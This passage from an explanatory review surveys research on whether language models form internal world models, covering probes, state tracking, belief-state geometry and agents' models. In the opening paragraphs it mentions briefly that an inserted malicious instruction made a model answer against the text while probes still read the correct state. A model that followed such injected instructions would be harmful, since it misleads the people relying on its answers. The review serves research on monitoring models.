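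A description of a situation has to include how the people and things in it are related, as well as what they are. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", a probe might find both names and both jobs without showing who has which job. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) addresses this with probes that identify the names and jobs separately, then match them using a part of the activation space in which words that belong together have similar vectors.

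The probes, trained on simple template sentences, also worked when the same facts appeared in short stories or in Spanish. They often remained correct when the model's answers contradicted the text, for example because of an inserted malicious instruction. Like the taxi network with a good map, a model can represent a situation correctly and still give a wrong answer. However, the situations described in these texts did not change over time.

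The evidence on spatial relations is weaker. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table". Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly, but the sentence names it, so a program that only looked for the word "above" would do as well.

Tehenan and colleagues also tested whether the average vector for "above and right" matched the sum of the vectors for "above" and "right". Across four such diagonal relations, the mean angle between the average vector and the sum was 67° in the full activation space and 6° after the researchers compressed the vectors to three dimensions. This additive geometry therefore describes only a small part of the activations. The researchers also steered the model towards a chosen relation, and counted an attempt as successful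 if the output contained the right word. An edit that only made the word "left" more likely could pass that test without changing how the model represents the scene.

### Composing a series of swaps

As in Othello, a transformer has too few layers to update a long story's situation one step at a time. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied how networks keep track despite this limit. They trained small language models, mainly Pythia-160M, to predict the order of three or five objects after each of 100 shuffles.

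Suppose the objects are A, B and C, and each shuffle swaps two positions.

| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C |
| 1 and 2 | B A C |
| 2 and 3 | B C A |
| 1 and 2 | C B A |
| 1 and 3 | A B C |

Whatever the objects are, the first two swaps together move the front one to the back, and the last two together move the back one to the front. A network can work out both combined moves at once, without knowing the order after the first two swaps. The next layer can combine the two moves, which cancel out. Each additional layer doubles the number of shuffles covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles. Belinda Li and colleagues call this the associative algorithm. Its intermediate results describe how a stretch of shuffles changes any starting order, rather than where the objects are at a given moment.

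Some networks first worked out whether the number of swaps was even or odd. This rules out half of the possible orders, because any given order can be reached by an even number of swaps or an odd number, but not both. For example, three objects have six possible orders, but four swaps starting from ABC can lead only to ABC, BCA or CAB. The networks then used something like the associative algorithm to choose among the remaining orders.

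To test this, the researchers changed the first shuffle in a sequence, then restored the original activations for the beginning of the sequence at one layer and checked whether the original answer returned. The opening stretch that no longer affected the answer grew exponentially with depth, whereas in a network that worked step by step it would grow by one position per layer. The accuracy of probes for the final order also rose exponentially with depth.

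Networks trained on the same task sometimes learned different methods, even when only the order of the training examples differed. Those that learned the plain associative algorithm generally did better on longer sequences. Belinda Li and colleagues note that their results are consistent with these algorithms but do not prove that the networks follow their exact steps. They also leave open whether language models use the same methods to track situations described in ordinary text.

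### Who put what in the cup

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies stories in which characters may not know what the others have done. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees the other. The correct answer to what each believes the cup contains is "coffee" for Carla and "unknown" for Bob.

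Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers Carla's question in four steps:

1. It labels the characters, objects and drinks by their order of appearance. Carla is the second character, the cup the second object and coffee the second drink.
2. It copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the position of the word "coffee", which now carries them alongside its own label.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model brings their labels to the final position. Attention then finds the drink with matching labels and retrieves its label, "second drink".
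4. The model uses that label to find the drink itself and retrieves the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. To test the last step, they wrote a second story with the characters in the opposite order and different drinks, so that Carla's cup came first and contained tea. They copied the activations at the final position from this story into a run on the original one. The model answered "tea" when they did this after layer 56 and "beer" when they did it between layers 34 and 52.

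Beer is the wrong answer in both stories, but it is the first drink in the original one. The copied activations must therefore have represented something like "the first drink" rather than the other story's answer, "tea".

The model uses another lookback if the story mentions that one character can see the other. It labels the sentence that says so, and when processing later words it uses the label to retrieve something about the character being watched. The stories have only two characters, so the experiments could not determine exactly what the model retrieves. Similar mechanisms appeared in two other models. Each experiment used 80 stories for which the model had answered the question correctly, so the results explain its successes better than its mistakes.

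### No running record of the boxes

Bob and Carla each fill one container, and nothing changes afterwards. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used stories in which objects are added to, removed from and moved between seven boxes. They trained probes on CodeLlama-13B's activations at the last word before the answer, such as "the" in "Box 1 contains the".

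| What the probe predicts about an object | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the seven boxes it is in, if any | Below 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Whether it is in the box named in the question | Nearly 0.9 | 0.5 |

These figures cover only objects mentioned in the story. The Othello network's activations at the latest move encode the whole board, whereas the language model's activations mostly encode the contents of one box, and only after the question names it.

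Tang and colleagues also probed the sentences that describe each change, in case the model kept a fuller record there, but they could not read the updated contents of the affected boxes from those sentences either. The model also did not seem to work through the changes from layer to layer. If it did, a box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but they were not. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant information from the whole story in parallel. However, a linear probe can also fail because it was trained to find the wrong description, as the first Othello probes showed.

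How the model handles removals also suggests that it has no complete record. When a story removes an object from a box, the model attaches a tag that makes it less likely to name that object at all, whichever box the question is about. If a story has a coin in each of two boxes and Ann removes one coin, a tag on "coin" could make the model fail to mention the other. Tang and colleagues used the tag to predict several kinds of mistake, confirmed that the model made them, and partly corrected them by cancelling the tag.

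### Unspoken concepts in Claude

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of concepts that its Claude models use without writing them down. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer Claude models have surpassed.

The researchers read these concepts with a method called the Jacobian lens. They measured how small changes to the activations at each layer affect the network's final vectors, at the same position and later in the text, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts. This gives a table J for each layer, which they use to score every word in the vocabulary:

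scores = W · norm(J*h*)

Here *h* is the residual stream at one position, norm rescales the result, and W contains the network's own weights for turning its final vector into word scores. The highest-scoring words name concepts that the model is ready to output, even if it never does.

For example, the researchers gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

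Swapping the intermediate concepts worked at earlier layers than swapping the answers. This suggests that the model uses a concept such as "spider" to work out the answer, and that the direction for "spider" doesn't simply contain the number 8. According to commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), Neel Nanda, who found the linear Othello board, replicated some of the study's findings on an open-weight model.

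The researchers also removed the ten strongest of these concepts at each position across many layers. Claude could still extract answers from a passage about as well as before, but its accuracy on the two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Finding a fact stated in a text may therefore depend little on these concepts, while inferring something from the text often depends on them more.

These results are relevant to tracking situations because they show that a model can infer something unstated and use it in further reasoning, as a reader must do to realise that the blue box is empty. But the experiments did not test stories in which objects move. The lens also treats concepts as an unordered collection, so if it found "coin", "key", "red" and "green", it would not show which object was in which box.

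It also holds only a few unrelated things at once. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the earlier words were among the strongest concepts at any point. If a story involves more objects than that, the model probably has to store the details elsewhere, such as in the activations at earlier words, where attention can retrieve them.

### Where tracking breaks down

Drożdż and Heilbron compared language models with 48 people on short, natural-sounding stories about objects moving between places. People became less accurate as the number of objects, places and moves increased. When they had to write an object's final location, their accuracy fell from 87% on the simplest stories to 65% on the hardest they read. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B stayed close to 100%, even on harder stories that people did not read.

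Smaller models also did well when they only had to give the correct ending a higher probability than a wrong one. Pythia's accuracy rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion, and reached human level at 410 million. Replacing the objects with invented words made little difference, so the models were not relying on where such objects are usually found.

The comparison favours the models in one respect, because people had 40 seconds to read a story and 15 to answer, while a transformer can attend to every word of the story as it answers. Every question was also about where an object had ended up. If the text names the object and its new place for each move, a model can answer by finding that object's latest move, without following the other objects.

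*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) shows how much the kind of update matters to state tracking. Its benchmark, StateBench, tests four kinds of update to a set of variables. Its November 2026 results cover Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, Sol and Luna.

| Update | Example | Results on long inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Set once | x is 4 and never changes | Good |
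| Overwrite | x is 4, then becomes 2 | Good |
| Change by an amount | x goes up by 5 | Fall to chance |
| Swap | x and y trade values | Fall to chance |

The models' accuracy on the last two kinds fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. When a variable is overwritten, a model only needs to look up the latest value. After a series of additions or swaps, the answer can depend on every earlier step, so missing one can make it wrong. This pattern is consistent with models being better at looking things up than at updating a record, although the test did not examine their activations.

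Training on the task helped but did not remove the problem. Small transformers trained on sequences of up to 256 updates learned to handle overwriting at those lengths but became unreliable on longer sequences, and they never fully learned the tasks with swaps. Networks that carry a state forward and update it at every token did much better, handling up to 64,000 updates of every kind except swaps.

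### One model or several?

Despite these failures, language models may still represent situations in part. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition allows for local world models, which match the world only in some states. A model that represents the contents of one box when asked about it fits that description better than that of a complete record. Nobody has found a complete record in a general-purpose language model in the tests of moving objects.

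The parts share some mechanisms. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama mostly uses different attention heads to link objects to boxes in the opening description than in later sentences that add an object. But both sets of heads do a similar job, and both pass on the objects' positions in the text in the same part of the activation space. This shared format could let a model retrieve information the same way in many stories without combining everything into a single scene.

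Other results suggest that a model can keep several versions of the same information for different purposes. In the Anthropic study, researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal concept of Spanish with French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The study also cites Bogdan and Lindsey, who found that models store facts about the person currently under discussion differently from facts about people mentioned earlier. Only the facts about the current person were available for answering direct questions.

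A general model of the situation should also work regardless of how a text presents it. In StateBench, smaller open models did much worse on the same sequence of updates when it was written as changes to spreadsheet cells than when it was written in a format common in tests that use long texts. Their ability to track a situation therefore depended partly on the wording.

The evidence so far favours several local representations, which the model looks up and combines as needed. This evidence comes mostly from short, artificial stories and older models, so newer, more capable models may keep fuller records. They can also write down the state after each step and read it back. A model that does this for Ann's boxes has a complete, up-to-date record, but part of it is in the text the model has written rather than in its activations.

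## Why would learning to predict produce a model of the world?

The best prediction of what comes next in a sequence can depend on the hidden state behind the sequence. For a network that predicts as well as possible, statistics and models are therefore not opposites, though the dispute about world models often treats them that way. The contrast does hold for simple statistics, such as how often two words occur together.

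### Histories with the same future

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. A process repeats a cycle of three digits: a 0, a 1 and a random digit. Someone starts watching at an unknown point in the cycle and tries to predict the next digit.

| Digits seen so far | Next in the cycle | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
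|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any of the three | 50% | 50% |
| 1, 0 | The 0 or the 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 0, 1 | The random digit | 50% | 100% |

The forecast for the next digit is the same in all three cases, but the forecasts for the digit after it differ. A predictor that kept only its forecast for the next digit would lose information it needs one step later.

Two histories are in the same predictive state if each possible continuation has the same probability after both. An ideal predictor can discard everything about a history except its predictive state. In random Othello games, two transcripts that lead to the same board, with the same player to move, are in the same predictive state. An ideal predictor therefore needs only the board and the player to move, and it has to distinguish any two boards from which the games could continue differently. For these games, learning the full statistics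 of the sequences amounts to tracking the board.

The argument has two limits. First, infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same sequences, so prediction can reveal only those differences between hidden states that eventually affect the data. Second, the argument applies most strictly to recurrent networks, which can't recover anything they drop from the state they carry forward. A transformer can attend to earlier tokens again, so Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers represent predictive states rather than assuming it.

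### One observation, then another

The main test used a process with three hidden states. At each step, the process has a 90% chance of staying in its current state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the other two. It then produces a letter, usually A in state 1, B in state 2 and C in state 3. Each state produces its usual letter 85% of the time and each of the other two letters 7.5% of the time.

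An observer who sees only the letters starts with a probability of one third for each state. If the first letter is A, Bayes' rule gives

*p*(state 1 | A) = (⅓ × 0.85) / (⅓ × 0.85 + ⅓ × 0.075 + ⅓ × 0.075) = 0.85.

If the second letter is B, the observer first adjusts each state's probability for a possible move between states, then multiplies it by that state's chance of producing B, and finally rescales the results to add up to 100%.

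| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After A | 85% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| After a possible move | 77.3% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Times the chance of B | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| After A, B | 35.5% | 59.3% | 5.2% |

If the letters came in the order B, A, the probabilities for states 1 and 2 would swap, so counting letters isn't enough. Researchers call such a list of probabilities a belief state, though the term doesn't imply that a network believes anything. The process has only three hidden states, but different histories can lead to infinitely many belief states, so predicting the process optimally is more complicated than generating it.

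### A fractal in the residual stream

We can plot each belief state as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The points for all possible histories form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer, with 64 numbers per token, on letters from this process. A linear regression from its final activations to the three probabilities reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the histories, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

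This process is an easy case, however, because the probabilities of the next letter determine the probabilities of the states. The network might therefore be representing only its own output, in which case the result would not count as an emergent world model in the sense defined earlier.

A second process avoids this problem. It repeatedly produces two random digits, followed by a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match. Many of its 36 belief states give the same forecast for the next digit. Distances between the network's representations of these states closely followed the distances between the belief states themselves (R² = 0.95), but followed the differences between next-digit forecasts much less closely (R² = 0.31). The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers, perhaps because the last layer needs only the forecast for the next digit.

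These experiments did not test whether the network updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Perfect prediction also does not require a linear representation, since Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that solves the second task without one.

Bayes' rule works through a sequence one step at a time, while attention handles all the earlier tokens in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how a one-layer transformer deals with this on processes of the same three-state kind. They found that attention adds up a separate correction for each letter, and that older letters count for less:

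estimate = starting probability + Σ (probability given that letter alone − starting probability)

For the letters A, B in the example above, this formula gives 51%, 63% and −14%, but the correct probabilities are 36%, 59% and 5%. After attention, the activations formed a distorted fractal, much like the one the formula predicts. After the MLP, they closely matched the correct fractal.

### Many hidden processes at once

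A full belief state needs a probability for every possible hidden state, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of states grows. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on five small hidden processes running side by side. Each token was one of 432 arbitrary symbols, each representing one combination of the five processes' outputs. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10.

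By the end of training, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations, whereas tracking every combination would have required 135. The researchers then linked the processes so that tracking them separately made predictions worse. The networks still began by representing the processes separately and only gradually used more dimensions.

This may help explain how a network with 512 numbers per token can represent an Othello board. Probes find a few directions per square, which fit in 512 dimensions, whereas giving every possible board its own dimension would take far more.

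### Hidden states behind ordinary text

In real text, the hidden state includes the kind of source that produced it. In 2025, Simplex, the research organisation behind much of this work, illustrated this with 29 coins whose chances of heads range evenly from 1/30 to 29/30. Suppose a network has learned from all of them and now sees tosses of the fair one. After a single head, the best forecast for another head rises from 50% to about 66%, because the coin is now more likely to be one that favours heads. The forecast starts out correct, becomes less accurate, and then improves as further tosses show which coin it is. Simplex found the same pattern in trained networks. The chess networks' estimates of player skill fit this account, since a player's skill is also a hidden property of the source.

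Nobody knows the true hidden states behind ordinary text, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, generated text with a known hidden variable. The language model Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions, set by the variable. At each token, the variable kept its value with 95% probability and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone.

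An ideal observer who knew the whole procedure could identify the current direction 76.2% of the time. A linear probe on the new network was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. But a probe on a control network was right about 52% of the time on the same documents, even though that network was trained on text in which the variable could jump to any of the other directions. Most of the probe's success therefore doesn't require the network to have learned the ring.

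Better evidence for the ring comes from the average activations for the eight directions. Jerpelea used only the text before the variable first changed, so that traces of neighbouring directions alone could not create a ring. Of the 2,520 ways to order eight points around a circle, the true order fitted best in the network trained on the ring, but not in the control networks. The network had apparently learned which hidden states follow which, though the ring explained only 38% of the variation among the averages.

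Evidence from a large model trained on real text is still weak. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that might encode such probabilities and found 13 candidates. In five of them, the supposed probabilities predicted the model's output better than any single feature. Only one of the five also responded well to steering. That group seems to distinguish first, second and third person, but its predictive advantage disappeared for mixtures of the three, where a belief state should help most.

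### Which statistics shape the representation?

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trains transformers on a world simple enough that several candidate statistics can be compared exactly. A walker starts at the centre of a grid and takes 20 steps. In one version it must return to the start, and all paths that do so are equally likely. In another it must end at one of two points on either side, and in a third it must return to the start while avoiding obstacles. The transformers see up to eight moves and predict the next one.

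Suppose the walker in the first version has gone two squares to the right and has 18 steps left. Its next step is left with a probability of 31%, right with 20%, and up or down with about 25% each. In all three versions, the walker's position and the number of steps taken are enough to predict its whole future.

Predicting only the next step can require less information than predicting the whole future. In the first version, a walker back at the start is equally likely to go in any direction, whether it has taken two steps or four. In the version with obstacles, three positions allow only up and down, with equal probability, although their futures after that step differ.

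The researchers found that different statistics shape the activations at different stages. Just after the first attention step, the activations depend almost entirely on three quantities:

*x*/*t*, *y*/*t* and log *t*

Here *x* and *y* give the walker's position and *t* is the number of steps taken. A linear formula in these three quantities explained 86–99% of the variation in the activations. The activations were arranged in nearly the same way in well-trained networks for all three versions. This arrangement separated the three positions between the obstacles, even though they have the same next-step probabilities. The networks were much less alike after the MLP, and near the output each network's activations followed the next-step probabilities of its own version.

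The network represents left and right by roughly opposite vectors, and does the same for up and down. Attention averages the vectors for all the moves so far. After right, right and up, the average corresponds to (2/3, 1/3), which is the walker's position divided by the number of steps. The average doesn't preserve the order of the moves, which doesn't affect the future.

The position is therefore a weighted sum of the moves, as in tic-tac-toe, and would not count as a learned world model under the earlier definition. The study adds an explanation of why the activations take this form, part of which is the transformer's design. The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks, which predicted the next step equally well. Probes could read the same quantities from their activations, but these quantities were mixed with much other information. Predicting well thus requires a network to have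 certain information available, but doesn't determine how the network arranges it.

### When prediction requires less than the full state

Training rewards a network only for predicting well from the histories in its data. Shortcuts can be enough if the data rarely includes situations where they fail, as with the networks trained on efficient taxi routes. The theory describes a predictor that is ideal for every sequence the process can produce, but a network may not need to be ideal to do well on a limited training set.

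Different states can also allow the same next tokens, as with the street intersections that the taxi network groups by their permitted turns. A good predictor eventually has to distinguish two such states if they lead to different continuations later, but otherwise distinguishing them doesn't improve its predictions. Once an Othello board is full, for example, the disc colours determine the winner, but there are no more moves to predict.

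A network may also lack the capacity to represent everything that would help it predict. Shai and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that full belief states for realistic board games or natural language would not fit in the residual stream, so a network would have to compress them. Training also favours whatever improves predictions most. In Jerpelea's documents, each token gave only slight evidence about the hidden variable, so most of the new network's activations represented ordinary features of language.

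### Predicting several tokens at once

If next-token prediction leaves out parts of the world, training a network to predict several tokens ahead might help. In theory, a perfect predictor wouldn't benefit, because predicting one token at a time perfectly already requires the same predictive states as predicting several. Real networks are imperfect, though, and *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* reports both benefits and drawbacks.

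Suppose the training data contains two routes, A → C → E and B → D → E. A network that also has to predict two steps ahead learns that both C and D lead to E. In a minimal linear model, training to predict E two steps after A strengthened the link from A to C, but also wrongly strengthened the link from A to D, a step found in neither route.

Larger networks trained on 100-node graphs showed the same trade-off. On a random graph, predicting four steps instead of one made activations more similar for different histories that shared a goal and next position. The similarity rose from 0.29 to 0.44, but the average probability of certain illegal shortcuts also rose, from about 3 to 10 in 100,000.

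The researchers then trained networks on the shortest taxi routes through Manhattan. To discourage shortcuts, they also trained some of the networks to predict the activations they would later produce on the true route, a method labeled "anchoring" in the table. The last column gives the share of routes that succeeded when random legal turns replaced about 1% of the network's choices.

| Turns predicted in training | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction, precision | Detours |
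|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.6% | 10.8% | 35.7% | 69.2% |
| 4 | 96.4% | 11.9% | 29.8% | 70.8% |
| 8 | 96.4% | 11.4% | 29.3% | 71.6% |
| 8, with anchoring | 96.7% | 14.3% | 28.5% | 73.3% |

Predicting more turns made the taxi's location easier to read but made the networks worse at telling different states apart. Without anchoring, the gains in compression were no larger than the uncertainty in the scores. Even with anchoring, the networks passed only about one in seven compression tests. The random-walk network described earlier passed half of them after learning to predict only the next turn, although it was much larger and learned from far more routes. The choice of routes may therefore matter more than how many turns a network has to predict.

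### Agents that must contain a model

Richens and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion, but about agents that pursue goals. As described earlier, they proved that anyone can recover the probabilities of what each action does from the choices of an agent that is good enough at multi-step goals. The theorem assumes that

- the environment has finitely many states, fixed rules and at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other
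- the agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice when given the same history and goal
- for every goal with up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Suppose a button opens a door 70% of the time. We offer an agent a choice between two goals for its next ten presses. It can step left first and aim for the door to open at most *k* times, or step right first and aim for more than *k*. If *k* is 6, "more than 6" is the better choice because it has a 65% chance of success. If *k* is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62% chance. A perfect agent therefore switches from right to left between these two values, and from that switch we can infer that the button works about 70% of the time. More presses give a more precise estimate.

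In general, the error in the estimate of a probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with a probability of 50% and goals of 51 steps, the error is at most 14 percentage points, even if the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent. But for an event with a probability of 1%, the error could be as large as 2 percentage points even for a perfect agent. That is twice the probability itself, so the agent may contain almost no information about how likely the event is.

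Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's last assumption, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their environment, though the guarantee is weaker for agents that choose at random.

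*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) questions how general such agents can be. It proves that if an imperfect agent bases its choices only on the goal and the current state, then for any failure rate below 100%, there is a goal long enough that the agent fails more often than that. This is consistent with the original theorem, which requires success only on goals up to a chosen length. Lu and colleagues propose checking an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time, so that ignorance of other transitions doesn't affect the result. Their check compares the agent's choices with the transition's true probability, so it works only when the tester already knows that probability.

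The theorem does not apply directly to the Othello network, which predicts moves and has no goals to choose between. Even where it applies, it doesn't show that a probe would find the model. An agent could be an enormous lookup table, like the tic-tac-toe program described earlier. The method would recover the button's 70% by comparing many entries, although no entry contains that number and the agent never uses it to plan. Richens and colleagues state that their proof does not show how an agent uses the model.

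They also consider it an advantage to rely on behaviour, because their method uses no trained probe that might supply part of the answer. They warn that intervention experiments can be circular if researchers assume that an agent will respond sensibly to a changed internal state. This objection is weak against the Othello experiments, which measured whether the predicted moves changed correctly.

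Behaviour can also fail to reveal a model that probes would find, as it did with the taxi network trained on random walks. This could happen when an agent represents its world well but plans badly.
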